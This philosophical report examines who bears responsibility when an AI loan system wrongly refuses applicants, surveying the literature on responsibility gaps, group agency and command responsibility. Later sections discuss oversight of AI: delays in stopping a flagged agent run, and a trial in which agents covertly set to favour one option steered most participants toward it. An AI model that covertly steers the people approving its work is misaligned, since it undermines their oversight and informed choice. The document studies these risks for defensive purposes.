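Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable for harm, before or after it happens, by communicating that they are doing so, just as they would give consent. Dane Leigh Gogoshin explains in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024) that Kiener restricts this power to people who took part in developing or using the AI system. Someone who exercises the power may then owe the victims an explanation and an apology, and may have to check on them and take precautions against similar harm. Kiener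 concedes that the effect may be limited.

Someone who voluntarily promises to account for a decision can become answerable for it immediately, but the promise makes him blameworthy only if he breaks it. Suppose the bank's manager puts his name and telephone number on every refusal letter and promises to account for the decision. The applicant can now demand an explanation from him personally. If his arrangements were reasonable, he is not to blame for the refusal just because he made the promise. But if he ignores her calls, he breaks the promise, and she can blame him for that.

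Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can reply with his later idea of abundance. If everyone who contributed is already answerable, the volunteer creates no new responsibility and only gives others permission to single him out, which makes it fair to start with him. Kiener (2025) develops strict answerability and taking responsibility together in a book.

Trystan Goetze (2022) argues that computer professionals have a moral duty to take responsibility for the systems they design. Gogoshin is more sceptical. She draws on the philosopher Bruce Waller's distinction between taking charge of something, as a captain does of a ship, and being morally responsible for it. People can decide to take charge, but she denies that they can legitimately take moral responsibility. She also suspects that taking responsibility requires a certain privilege, and warns that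 blaming people for what they cannot control often makes them helpless and apathetic. A contract stating that the bank's reviewer "takes responsibility" for all 240 decisions would not give her more than two minutes for each.

### Managing without a culprit

Gogoshin accepts that AI can cause harm for which nobody is clearly to blame, and asks what we would lose in such cases. She surveys what philosophers have said about the point of praise and blame and identifies two main purposes. One is to encourage responsible behaviour and so prevent harm. The other is to get people to deal with harm they have caused, by explaining, apologising and making amends. Both help people trust one another and cooperate.

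Blame can serve these purposes badly. It may teach people to avoid blame instead of harm, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit only because he fears a fine. Gogoshin takes two industrial examples from Waller, who writes that Toyota in its early years punished assembly workers for mistakes, often by firing them. Workers hid small problems until they became large ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. The company then began to treat reporting a problem as a useful contribution and to look for causes beyond the individual worker. It became known for quality. Waller says that air traffic control also cut errors dramatically by examining them as signs of problems in the system instead of individual negligence.

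These examples are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of dropping blame. Toyota also started asking workers for their ideas and acting on them, which might have helped anyway. And while factory workers can see a defective car, a bank's reviewers usually can't tell when a refusal was wrong, so they would miss most of these mistakes even if they felt free to report them. The bank would have to look for errors deliberately, for example by lending to a random sample of the people the system would refuse.

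Gogoshin proposes control before deployment. The people with a legitimate stake in a system should endorse its use, knowing what it does, how often it fails and the range of ways it can fail. They should also consider how necessary it is and whether it serves the public interest. She thinks that with such consent, people could tolerate the remaining errors and deal with the consequences together. She does not want malicious wrongdoers to get away with grave harm, but thinks justice need not involve retribution or even punishment. She accepts that her proposal may look idealised. It would be difficult at the bank, where applicants have a stake but would probably disagree about how many bad loans must be prevented to justify one wrong refusal.

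In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2020) denies that technology has created a responsibility gap. He disagrees both with pessimists, some of whom want to halt AI, and with optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that it exists. In Gogoshin's summary, Tigard thinks our responsibility practices are already diverse and flexible enough to apply to machines in some ways. Gogoshin is less confident in those practices because she thinks they often work badly among humans too.

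Their disagreement is partly an old one about emotion. Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that a central question in the debate is how much the "reactive attitudes" matter, meaning responses such as resentment and gratitude that people direct at one another for how they behave. Someone who thinks resentment is essential to taking wrongdoing seriously will be more troubled than Gogoshin when there is no one to blame.

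Even without that disagreement, AI could threaten the purposes that Gogoshin wants to protect. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Tatdanai Khomkhunsorn (2025) denies a gap in culpability but finds gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Dropping blame might make the bank's manager more willing to hear about errors, but somebody would still have to tell him that preventing them is his job.

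### Sharing responsibility before anything goes wrong

Eva Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks looking for someone to hold liable leaves out too much. She draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Apel held that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares responsibility for identifying common problems and making sure somebody deals with them. Young, writing about sweatshops, argued that everyone whose actions help sustain an injustice shares responsibility for changing it. That includes shoppers, companies, governments and even the exploited workers, though what each must do depends on their position and power.

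Buddeberg applies this to AI. Its supply chain includes people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data on very short contracts for little pay, and most users of AI know nothing about them. She wants the public to keep examining whether the technology and the rules that govern it are just. At the bank, this would raise questions broader than any single refusal, such as whether lenders should penalise people for having a short credit history. Customers, employees and legislators could press for an answer. This scrutiny would not settle who is responsible for refusing the van buyer's application, and Buddeberg does not offer it as a replacement for individual responsibility.

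Smith and colleagues propose dividing responsibility case by case. Before anyone used a system on patients, doctors and developers would agree on a shared model of responsibility and criteria for applying it, but not on fixed percentages. After an incident, a review would use the criteria to decide how much responsibility each party bore. The developer would answer for contributing to the information behind the harmful decision, and the doctor for making that decision. The development company would bear its share as a group, because it would be nearly impossible to trace a bad recommendation to one programmer.

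In the pneumonia case, for instance, the company might be responsible under these criteria for misleading patterns it could have found in its data, and the doctor for ignoring something any doctor knows. Both would bear a share of the responsibility if an asthmatic died at home. If the system had made a mistake no doctor could have spotted, the company's share would be much larger. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the parties could pool the cost of compensation through insurance, and that independent clinicians should test systems before hospitals use them.

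A company that can currently leave responsibility with the doctor may not want such an agreement. Smith and colleagues answer that doctors who must carry all the responsibility would be justified in refusing to use the system, so the company could lose its market. Being able to refuse gives an organised profession some bargaining power, but the bank's reviewer has very little because the bank can hire someone else.

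### Small shares and weak parties

Spreading responsibility among many people may leave less blame than the wrong seems to deserve. A loan officer who deliberately and wrongly refused 1,500 people in a year would have done something very wrong. But suppose the bank's wrong refusals happened because a tester skipped one test, the manager didn't read the manual and the reviewer hurried. Each lapse looks minor, and together they do not obviously add up to a serious wrong. Kiener's claim that responsibility isn't divided like a pie does not solve this, because each person can be answerable for the whole harm without being seriously to blame for it.

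Some of the shortfall disappears when we look more closely at the lapses. The manager's failure to follow the manual was not minor, because the system handles 60,000 applications a year. If the bank set targets that made such lapses likely, it may also be more to blame than anyone who works there. Some shortfall may remain where many people make small mistakes that combine in ways nobody could have expected. We should probably accept it, since the alternative is to blame people for more than they did.

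In practice, the blame may fall on whoever is easiest to hold responsible. Smith and colleagues worry that the doctor becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that belongs partly to others. They quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson, which had an oncology version that ranked cancer treatments, makes recommendations and does not decide what a doctor should do. If a doctor cannot see how the system reaches its recommendations, she may be blamed for following a bad one or for rejecting a good one. Her employer will usually pay the compensation, but her regulator can still end her career. Software developers have no comparable professional regulator.

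The argument from choice offers the reviewer some protection, because she chose less than anyone else. Abundance offers her less, since it makes her answerable along with everyone else, and the applicant may know only her name, from the letter. An agreement between the bank and the developer could also leave her exposed if she had no part in making it. An agreement that required the manager to sign the refusals and take applicants' calls would help her more.

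## The view that the machine, or the human and machine together, bears a share

So far, this report has considered whether people and the companies they work for should answer for the decision to refuse the van buyer. The AI system also contributed, but only as a storm contributes to a shipwreck. Some philosophers think that a system which pursues goals and follows rules does more than this and acts together with the people who use it. Others think that an organisation of people and AI systems can deserve blame in its own right, or that the machine itself can.

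### Acting under supervision

In 2016 two companies responded differently to crashes involving their self-driving cars. On 14 February one of Google's test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside the car. Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017) that either response can be reasonable, depending on who is supervising the car.

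Nyholm grades agents by what they can do. The simplest kind pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings, like a robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also obeys rules about how it may pursue the goal. A supervised agent does this under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and respond by defending its conduct or changing it. A self-driving car heads for a destination, follows traffic rules and defers to a driver or to engineers, but it cannot discuss its reasons. A small child is in much the same position, though able to do many more things.

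Nyholm then asks whose idea the activity was. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. But if the parent asks the child to rake leaves and checks the work, the two are gardening together, even if the child does most of it. The car is like the child raking leaves, because the passenger chose the destination, and lawmakers and designers chose the rules.

Nyholm argues that a machine can act together with a human and still bear none of the responsibility. He compares them to an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The robbery was the adult's idea and the adult would step in if necessary, but the child holds the gun. Yet we hold only the adult responsible. Similarly, a driver who supervises a car on autopilot is responsible for how it drives. If its engineers monitor the car and keep updating it, they are responsible instead. Nyholm also holds officers responsible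 when they send a robot into battle, in line with the military idea of command responsibility.

Cases with several supervisors are harder. The owner of a car decides where it goes, but the manufacturer uses software updates to control how it drives there. Nyholm lists questions to ask in such cases: who supervises the system, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch what it does, and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and job roles matter too. He does not say how to divide responsibility between the owner and the manufacturer.

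At the bank, the answers to these questions point to different people. The reviewer supervises each recommendation and can reverse it, but only her superiors can switch the system off. The system applies a 20 per cent cut-off that she did not choose. The bank can best monitor the results because it sees who repays, and the developer knows most about how the system works. Most of the answers point to someone other than the reviewer, but the questions are not weighted.

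Nyholm accepts that a real responsibility gap could open if people lost control of a system and could not stop it. Like Smith and colleagues, he denies that unpredictability alone creates one.

### What acting together requires

In a 2020 reply to Nyholm in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, a critic accepts that current systems can have supervised agency but denies that this makes them partners in a joint action.

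Two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. Philosophers generally agree that acting together requires a shared intention, but they disagree about what that is. Margaret Gilbert thinks it involves commitments that give each person a claim on the other. If two people are walking together and one turns off without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Only someone who can owe something to another person can take part in this kind of joint action, which seems to rule out current AI. John Searle thinks each person must have an intention of the form "we intend to go for a walk". He regards the capacity for such intentions as a basic biological one, so a machine could not have it.

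Michael Bratman's account is less demanding. On his view, two people share an intention to do something when three conditions hold:

1. Each intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and through detailed plans that fit together.
3. They both know all this, and know that the other knows it.

Suppose the reviewer and a colleague intend to clear the day's files together. She plans to take the applications from new customers and he plans to take the rest, so their plans fit. If both planned to take only the easy files, one of them would have to change plans. A car can take someone home without either the car or the passenger intending that "we" drive home. The car has to drive to an address, and the passenger has to intend to use it to get there. The critic also considers groups with a boss, in which subordinates adopt the boss's orders as part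 of their own plans. Even there, everyone must intend the joint activity, so supervision is not enough.

The critic allows that an AI system could in principle meet Bratman's conditions, and this possibility is less remote than it was in 2020. The bank's system has no plan for the day, but an AI agent built on a language model could agree with the reviewer on who takes which files, and change its plan when she changes hers. Nyholm and his critic both take a functionalist approach, on which a system has an intention if it has a state that functions as one. A functionalist would find it hard to say what such an agent lacked on Bratman's account. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore would disagree. In *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, they argue that current systems operate within rigid boundaries and lack genuine agency. But even if the agent shared the reviewer's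 intention, it might be a partner only in the way the child with the gun is.

On the critic's simpler account, people are responsible for what AI systems do because they use them as instruments. People already use some agents, such as guard dogs, in this way. Whoever sells a guard dog should train it well enough for the job, make sure the buyer can control it and explain the risks. The owner should not use it where the danger to bystanders is too great. If the dog bites someone because the seller or owner neglected these duties, that person is responsible. It makes no difference that the dog is an agent, since using a dog with a 5 per cent chance of injuring a bystander is as serious as using an unpredictable machine with the same chance. If the risk was low and everybody took proper care, the injury is an accident. Designers of AI systems have stricter duties than dog trainers because they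 have much more control over what they make.

The instrument account seems better, because it explains the same judgements with fewer assumptions about machine minds. As the critic points out, Nyholm's questions are the ones we would ask about an instrument, and even the adult in the robbery uses the child as one. The choice between the two accounts makes little difference to the van buyer, since both hold people responsible. It would matter more if the reviewer claimed that the system was her partner and had let her down. On the instrument account, she should instead ask whether the developer sold the bank something unfit for the job, and whether the bank gave her a reasonable chance to use it properly.

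### An organisation with machines in it

When many small mistakes leave a shortfall in blame, philosophers who believe in group agents say the organisation may deserve the rest. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent because it can form a view of how things are, have aims and act on them. They also show that its view can differ from that of most of its members.

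Suppose three directors of the bank are deciding whether to give reviewers two minutes per file. They agree that two minutes is acceptable if and only if the system is accurate and reviewers can catch its remaining errors in that time.

| | Is the system accurate? | Can reviewers catch its errors? | Is two minutes acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
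| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion that follows, it adopts a timetable that two of the three directors oppose. The decision is still the bank's. List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what is at stake and has control over which option it takes. A bank with a functioning board can meet all three conditions.

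David Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, gives the example of the infected blood scandal, in which Britain's National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Many doctors, managers and politicians acted wrongly. But some contributed only a little, worked under pressure or did not fully understand the situation, so each person's culpability might be small. Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state was fully culpable for the catastrophe. A representative can apologise on a group's behalf, the group can pay compensation, and its victims can resent it.

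On this view the bank can be seriously to blame for 1,500 wrong refusals a year, even if the tester, the manager and the reviewer each made only a minor mistake. This is a better answer than accepting the shortfall, at least if the mistakes resulted from how the bank was run. As Thompson argued about governments, we should still examine what each person did. Otherwise the manager could avoid blame by blaming the bank.

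Storrs-Fox argues that AI could stop an organisation from being culpable. Most of us do not think a dog is guilty when it dirties a carpet, because dogs cannot grasp moral matters, and many philosophers think current AI systems cannot either. A company can grasp moral matters through its people, who might realise that they have cut too many corners and hire more experienced inspectors. Storrs-Fox imagines a future Boeing in which AI systems do much of the work of engineers, managers and inspectors. The remaining people could still give the company some moral understanding. But he argues that the company would be culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to it, which requires people in the right positions. He leaves open which positions those are.

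Suppose the bank lets AI systems set the lending policy, issue the refusals and answer the complaints, so no employee is in a position to notice that the refusals are unfair. Storrs-Fox's condition seems to excuse the bank for the unfair refusals, which would reward it for removing the people who might have objected. But the bank is like the driver who knows he has epilepsy. It had the necessary understanding when it chose this arrangement, so it can be culpable for the choice and for the kind of harm it could foresee. The excuse is more plausible if the arrangement grew out of many small changes and nobody considered the result as a whole, though a bank ought to check for that.

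Storrs-Fox argues against blaming the human staff as a group and leaving the machines out. On this argument, a company's left-handed employees are not a group agent, because they have no goals or decisions of their own as left-handers. They would not become one if AI systems replaced all the right-handers, leaving the left-handers as the only human staff. The argument is convincing for employees scattered through a company, but less so for a board of directors, which has its own procedures and may still consist entirely of people.

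Storrs-Fox also assumes that AI systems can be members of an organisation. If they are instruments instead, the bank is a group of people who use AI systems as equipment, and it was always the right party to hold responsible. He thinks that when an AI agent acts as a member of a group, the whole group can be responsible for what it does, and that this is often a reason to stop AI agents from acting outside such groups. The instrument account would support a similar rule, that no AI system may operate without an identifiable owner.

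### Blaming the machine itself

In a well-known 2004 paper, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that machines can be moral agents. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. If its actions can cause moral good or harm, they count it as a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind. They call such a system "accountable" for harm, meaning roughly that it is the source of the harm and a proper target for correction, but they do not conclude that it is responsible in the way a person is. Correction can mean modifying the system, disconnecting it or, in the worst case, deleting it.

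Noh, a researcher at Pusan National University, argues in a 2025 paper in the journal *Topoi* that people and AI systems should share responsibility for unforeseeable harm caused by AI. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, Noh argues that moral theories based on human capacities such as intention and free will make it practically impossible to hold either responsible for such harm. The problem is narrower than this suggests, because people can often foresee the kind of harm an AI system could cause.

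If the developer retrains the loan system so that it no longer underrates people with short credit histories, later applicants benefit, just as they would if a loan officer learned from her mistake. But retraining does not serve the second purpose that Gogoshin finds in blame, because it gives the van buyer no explanation, apology or amends. Correcting the system also does not imply that it was to blame, any more than repairing faulty brakes implies that the brakes were.

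A common objection is that a machine cannot suffer. Nyholm explains that this is why Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to hold an autonomous weapon responsible, since no punishment could hurt it. Apologies raise a similar problem. A chatbot could write the van buyer a moving letter, but it would probably feel no regret. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that AI systems probably have no conscious experience. They also note that the company providing an AI system is a third party to its conversations and shapes them. The van buyer might reasonably want the apology to come from that company or from the bank.

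A functionalist can reply that suffering is not essential. A sanction is meant to change conduct, and an apology is meant to acknowledge a wrong and undertake to do better. A system that could recognise its mistake, learn from it and repair the damage would achieve both. Companies have no feelings either, yet we fine them and accept their apologies. Nyholm's test for responsible agency also concerns what an agent can do, namely understand criticism and respond to it. The self-driving cars of 2017 clearly failed that test. It is harder to say that a language model fails it, because a model can discuss a refusal at length and change its recommendation when the applicant produces her invoices. However, the reasons it gives may not be what produced the recommendation.

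Companies differ from the loan system in ways that weaken the comparison. A company's apologies come from people who can feel ashamed of what it did, and some philosophers argue that a group can be blameworthy only because its members supply something like feeling. A company also has money to pay compensation and some power to keep its promises. The loan system has no money, and it cannot promise to treat the next applicant better, because the developer may replace it tomorrow. If a future system did have this kind of control over its own conduct, the functionalist's argument would be much harder to reject. Even then, blaming the system need not excuse anyone else. Experiments can test whether people in fact blame humans less when they can blame an AI system.

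List has proposed a rule for AI systems that count as agents. As *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his work, describes it, regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if either the designers have made the system moral or somebody has agreed to take over liability for what it does. The comment objects that the first condition is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that the agreements can fill a gap only by relying on claims about group responsibility that need their own justification. Kiener's objection to accepting blame in advance also counts against relying on these agreements, though a contract can still determine who pays.

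The law could also make the machine liable without deciding whether it has a mind, just as it allows companies to own property and to be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Someone would have to supply the money for this. Suppose the loan system became an electronic person with a fund of £500,000, and each of the 1,500 people it wrongly refuses in a year could claim £500. The claims would come to £750,000 a year, and the fund would be empty after eight months. Unless the bank or the developer had to refill it, they would have capped their own liability at £500,000. If they had to refill it, an ordinary insurance policy would serve the same purpose.

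The European proposal failed after broad opposition from experts, as *The Civilization Framework* (2026) recounts. The EU's AI Act assigns every duty to a human or corporate role. In the United States, a model law on electronic transactions from the 1990s already treated an automated agent as "a tool of the person" using it. *The Civilization Framework*, a design for communication between different people's AI agents, applies the same principle. However many agents pass a task along, the chain of responsibility ends with the person who created the agents.

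### Joint agency without joint blame

Some recent writers describe people and AI systems as acting together but still want people to be answerable for the results. Max Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, starts from the ethics of care, a tradition in feminist philosophy that bases morality on people's dependence on one another. Parks asks whether an AI system helps or hinders people in noticing and meeting one another's needs. At its best, the system is a "care prosthesis", which extends a person's ability to care as an artificial limb extends the ability to walk. A robot used in autism therapy can work like this if the therapist stays in the room, watches how the child reacts, adjusts the robot's prompts and is professionally answerable for the session. A companion robot sold to a lonely adult may have nobody in the therapist's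 role, and its manufacturer may disclaim responsibility for its emotional effects.

Parks requires that a person or an institution be answerable for every action that affects someone's life, and be able to give reasons, apologise and make amends. Before releasing a system, its developers would complete a "Care-Impact Assessment" naming the people who will do this. Parks also suggests imagining the system gone and asking whether people could still provide the care, even if more slowly. If they could not, the system is close to replacing them. The bank would pass this test too easily, because it could go back to using loan officers even if its reviewer now has no time to notice anyone's needs.

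Parks's treatment of a fatal crash shows that this approach can let people off too lightly. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her six seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. By design, it left emergency braking to the safety driver, who was not paying enough attention. Parks concludes that no one was in a position to recognise the pedestrian's need and respond competently. But the driver was there to watch the road, and Uber had chosen to rely on the driver's attention.

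*From Assistants to Agents*, which appeared in *AI and Ethics* in 2026, calls its subject "co-agency". In *Behind the Paper*, its author explains that an AI system's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, institutional goals and technical design, so we cannot find out who is responsible by looking only at the machine or only at its user. A follow-up, *From Fear to Framework*, sets out the framework's four dimensions as questions:

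- Initiative: who sets the process in motion?
- Decision scope: what kinds of decisions have people delegated, and how much do they matter?
- Oversight: who can monitor, review or change what happens?
- Responsibility attribution: who remains answerable if the outcome is harmful or disputed?

Suppose the bank replaces its system with an agent that requests documents, assesses the application and writes the refusal letter before the reviewer sees the file. Her job description has not changed, and she can still reverse the decision. But the agent now has the initiative and a wider scope, so oversight will not keep up unless she has more power to check its work. The framework is useful for spotting changes like this, but less useful for deciding who is to blame, because it poses that as its last question without explaining how to answer it. The follow-up describes its examples as illustrations,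 not empirical findings.

The word "co-agency" can also suggest that the machine bears part of the responsibility when nobody has argued that it does. *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency* (2026), which is about education, describes "ethical co-agency" as joint responsibility between a human and an AI system. But it gives humans primary responsibility and accountability for the outcomes, and it is unclear what responsibility the machine has. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* avoids the confusion by describing AI's ethical failures as failures of governance, which result from human choices about design and accountability.

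Parks's account would help the van buyer more than the co-agency framework would. The bank could answer the framework's last question by writing the manager's name on a chart, but Parks would also expect the manager to be able to explain the 20 per cent line to the buyer, apologise and correct the refusal.

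## Leading from behind: stepping back while remaining answerable

The bank's manager can explain a refusal to the van buyer, apologise for it and reverse it, even if he didn't decide her application. People who run organisations often answer for decisions that somebody else made. Some writers on management call a version of this "leading from behind". The leader lets others act first, but sets the direction, watches, steps in when needed and remains answerable. If this works with employees, it might also work with an AI system.

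### The shepherd and the flock

The image of leading from behind comes from Nelson Mandela's autobiography, *Long Walk to Freedom* (1994). Mandela took it from the regent of the Thembu people, who brought him up after his father died. The regent compared a leader to a shepherd who walks behind the flock and lets the most nimble animals go ahead. The rest follow without realising that he is directing them all.

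Linda Hill, a professor at Harvard Business School, applied the image of leading from behind to companies in a 2008 interview with the *Harvard Business Review*. According to CBS News' *Leading From the Rear*, she described leadership as a collective activity in which different people come forward at different times, depending on their strengths. A group that works like this can react quickly because it doesn't wait for orders from the front. Hill did not think this approach suited every situation, since in an emergency, for example, the leader may have to go to the front.

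Hill, in *Leading from Behind* (2010), argues for staying at the back because a team trying to make something truly original cannot know where it will end up, so the leader cannot plot its course in advance. But she insists that this "doesn't mean abrogating your leadership responsibilities". She compares the leader to a shepherd, who still keeps the flock together and uses his staff when it strays too far or into danger.

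Hill was writing about people, so extending her idea to AI is an analogy rather than an established doctrine. Her reason for stepping back does not carry over very well. She wants employees to come up with ideas the leader would never have had, whereas the bank wants to apply the same lending rule to everybody and steps back because checking every file costs money. But she also claims that a leader can let others go first and still be responsible for where they go, and that does carry over.

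*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) comes close to this idea. It places decisions on a spectrum according to who frames the problem, who redirects the work and who can answer for the result. In a "centaur" arrangement, a person frames and directs the work and AI contributes analysis. In a "minotaur" arrangement, AI drives the decision while people supervise, handle exceptions and remain formally accountable. The bank's arrangement looks like a centaur because a reviewer approves every decision, but the reviewer has two minutes for each file, so it works more like a minotaur. Jadad warns that organisations can drift from a centaur to a minotaur as the system improves and people challenge it less, while job titles and sign-offs stay the same.

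Someone who leads from behind lets the system go first, as someone who drifts does, but she does so deliberately and knows what she still has to do. Because Jadad's framework is a vocabulary rather than a study, it does not show that leading from behind works better than drifting. Jadad allows that research may find no consistent difference in performance between the arrangements.

### What the person at the back has to do

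A person who decides each case herself must meet the control and knowledge conditions when she makes the decision. If she lets a system decide, she must meet them at other times. Beforehand, she must choose a suitable system and set its goal and limits, which gives her control. While it runs, she must watch it to gain knowledge, and she has control if she can intervene, which she must do when necessary. Afterwards, she must answer for the result, because otherwise the applicant has nobody to ask.

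Suppose the bank stops asking the reviewer to confirm every recommendation. The system now sends out most decisions itself, the reviewer handles the rest, and the manager answers for all of them.

The manager's first task is to decide whether the system is fit for the job. *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman's paper on autonomous weapons, borrows from the political theorist Heather Roff the idea that a machine's autonomy is authority that people delegate to it. Before delegating it, they should ask whether the machine can do the task to a standard set in advance, and whether they ought to let it. The manager who filed the developer's manual unread asked neither question. He put the system in charge of decisions about people with short credit histories, whom it is bad at judging. Watching it carefully afterwards would reduce the harm but would not make this a good choice.

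Refusing to use a system can be a bad choice too. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* considers a commander who keeps a slower and less discriminating human process when a tightly constrained AI system could spare more civilians. Filler thinks this commander accepts avoidable harm to feel innocent. If the bank's loan officers would wrongly refuse twelve people a day and the system only six, a manager who kept the officers to avoid criticism would cause six more wrongful refusals a day.

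The system also needs a goal, and the developer chose the 20 per cent line by counting only the bank's money. A manager who leaves it in place because it came with the software has let the developer set the bank's goal. Suppose he thinks a wrong refusal should count for something, but is unsure how much. He could let the system grant loans to applicants whose chance of default is below 20 per cent, refuse those above 33 per cent and send everyone in between to the reviewer. If 30 of the day's 240 applications fall in that range, she has sixteen minutes for each instead of two, because the bank has left the other 210 to the system. The van buyer's application, at 25 per cent, is one of those she reviews.

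This limit relies on the score, which may be wrong. An applicant with a short credit history might get 40 per cent when she should get 15, and the reviewer would never see her file. The manual's warning suggests a second limit, that a person must agree before the system refuses anyone with a short history. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on the use of AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, sets limits by task instead. For instance, an agent may prepare the check on an invoice, but the finance department remains in charge of booking and paying it.

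A manager who monitors the system only by counting cleared files will learn that it is fast, but not whether it refuses the wrong people. To find that out, he could compare how it treats applicants with short and long credit histories, and lend to some of the people it would have refused. If the reviewer spends an hour a day on these checks, she has fourteen minutes for each of her 30 files.

She also needs to be able to stop the system quickly enough. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, divide the delay into the time until monitoring software flags a problem, the time until a person looks at it, and the time until somebody fixes it (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began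 reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The bank's system makes 30 decisions an hour, so it would make 75 more in two and a half hours. The manager could hold every refusal until the next morning, so that she had time to stop the system before the refusals did any harm.

Answering for the result takes more than keeping records. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences. A good log helps the manager find out what happened to the van buyer's application, but sending her a copy is not enough. She also needs him to explain why the bank drew the line where it did, and to correct the decision if it was wrong.

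Some refusals will still be wrong even when a manager carries out all five duties. In Kiener's view, he is answerable for them but not to blame. If he has neglected a duty, the applicant can say what he did wrong, which she could not do when everyone blamed the software.

The reviewer did not buy the system and cannot move the line, so the bank cannot make her responsible for either by calling her an "AI supervisor". She can watch the system and intervene, but only if the manager gives her time and does not punish her for stopping it. *The Integrator Advantage* warns against using employees as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems, and describes a person in that position as "formally responsible but practically powerless". Even a reviewer with enough time may miss faults, since people are often poor at monitoring automation.

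### Followers who cannot share the blame

The followers Hill describes have judgement of their own. Suppose the bank's loan officers decided applications while the manager led from behind. One officer might tell him that the 20 per cent line was unfair to people starting a business, and another might refuse to apply it. An officer who knew the line was unfair and applied it anyway would share the blame. A leader who steps back from such a group gains its members' judgement, and they answer for the decisions alongside him.

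The loan system supplies neither. A newer AI agent could at least point out that a rule seemed unfair, and a sensible manager would listen, but the agent could not answer for the refusals if he ignored it. Nobody at the front can now bear the share of the blame that a loan officer would have borne. So a person who leads a machine from behind has more to do and fewer excuses than one who leads people from behind. Filler reaches the same conclusion about commanders, whose burden he thinks grows as their systems become more capable and complex.

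The system can sometimes adapt, though it cannot learn from criticism as an officer would. Jadad describes a leader who keeps overriding a system in a certain kind of case. The system adjusts its thresholds in response, and she refines her rules of thumb for judging it. Jadad calls this "co-adaptability". At the bank it could work well if the reviewer's overrides were right. But if she shared the developer's suspicion of irregular incomes, the system would learn that prejudice too, so the manager would need to check the results against repayments.

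The other difficulty is that an AI system may steer the person at the back without her realising it, as the shepherd steers the sheep in Mandela's image. The reviewer sees the files that the system sends her, perhaps with a summary that it has written. If the summary mentions the van buyer's missed payment but omits the buyer's three years of invoices, the reviewer may decide exactly as the system would have and believe that the decision was hers.

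Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant worked with an AI agent that the researchers had covertly assigned to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The figure alone does not show how much the agent influenced them, since that depends on how many would have chosen the same option without it. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any arrangement in which the system prepares the choice and a person approves it.

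The bank can make steering harder by having the reviewer read each application first and by having someone other than the system pick a random sample of decisions for her to check. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing the people who approve decisions by giving them deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they override. Airport security in the United States already does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray feeds that screeners watch.

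Suppose the manager plants 20 plainly wrong refusals in the reviewer's files over a month and she reverses only five. Her approval is then weak evidence that a refusal is right, and he can no longer treat it as a safeguard. She may catch an even smaller share of errors in her ordinary work, since Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. If she misses most of the planted files even with sixteen minutes for each, the manager should check what the screen shows her before he blames her.

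### What commanders answer for

Armies have long had to decide when someone who was elsewhere answers for what others did. The closest legal model for leading from behind is command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes that her forces commit if three conditions hold:

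1. She had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces, and the crimes resulted from her failure to control them properly.
2. She knew that they were committing or about to commit the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances.
3. She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

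These conditions resemble the duties to watch and to intervene. The second condition covers what a commander should have known, so she cannot avoid responsibility by choosing not to look. The third covers only measures within her power.

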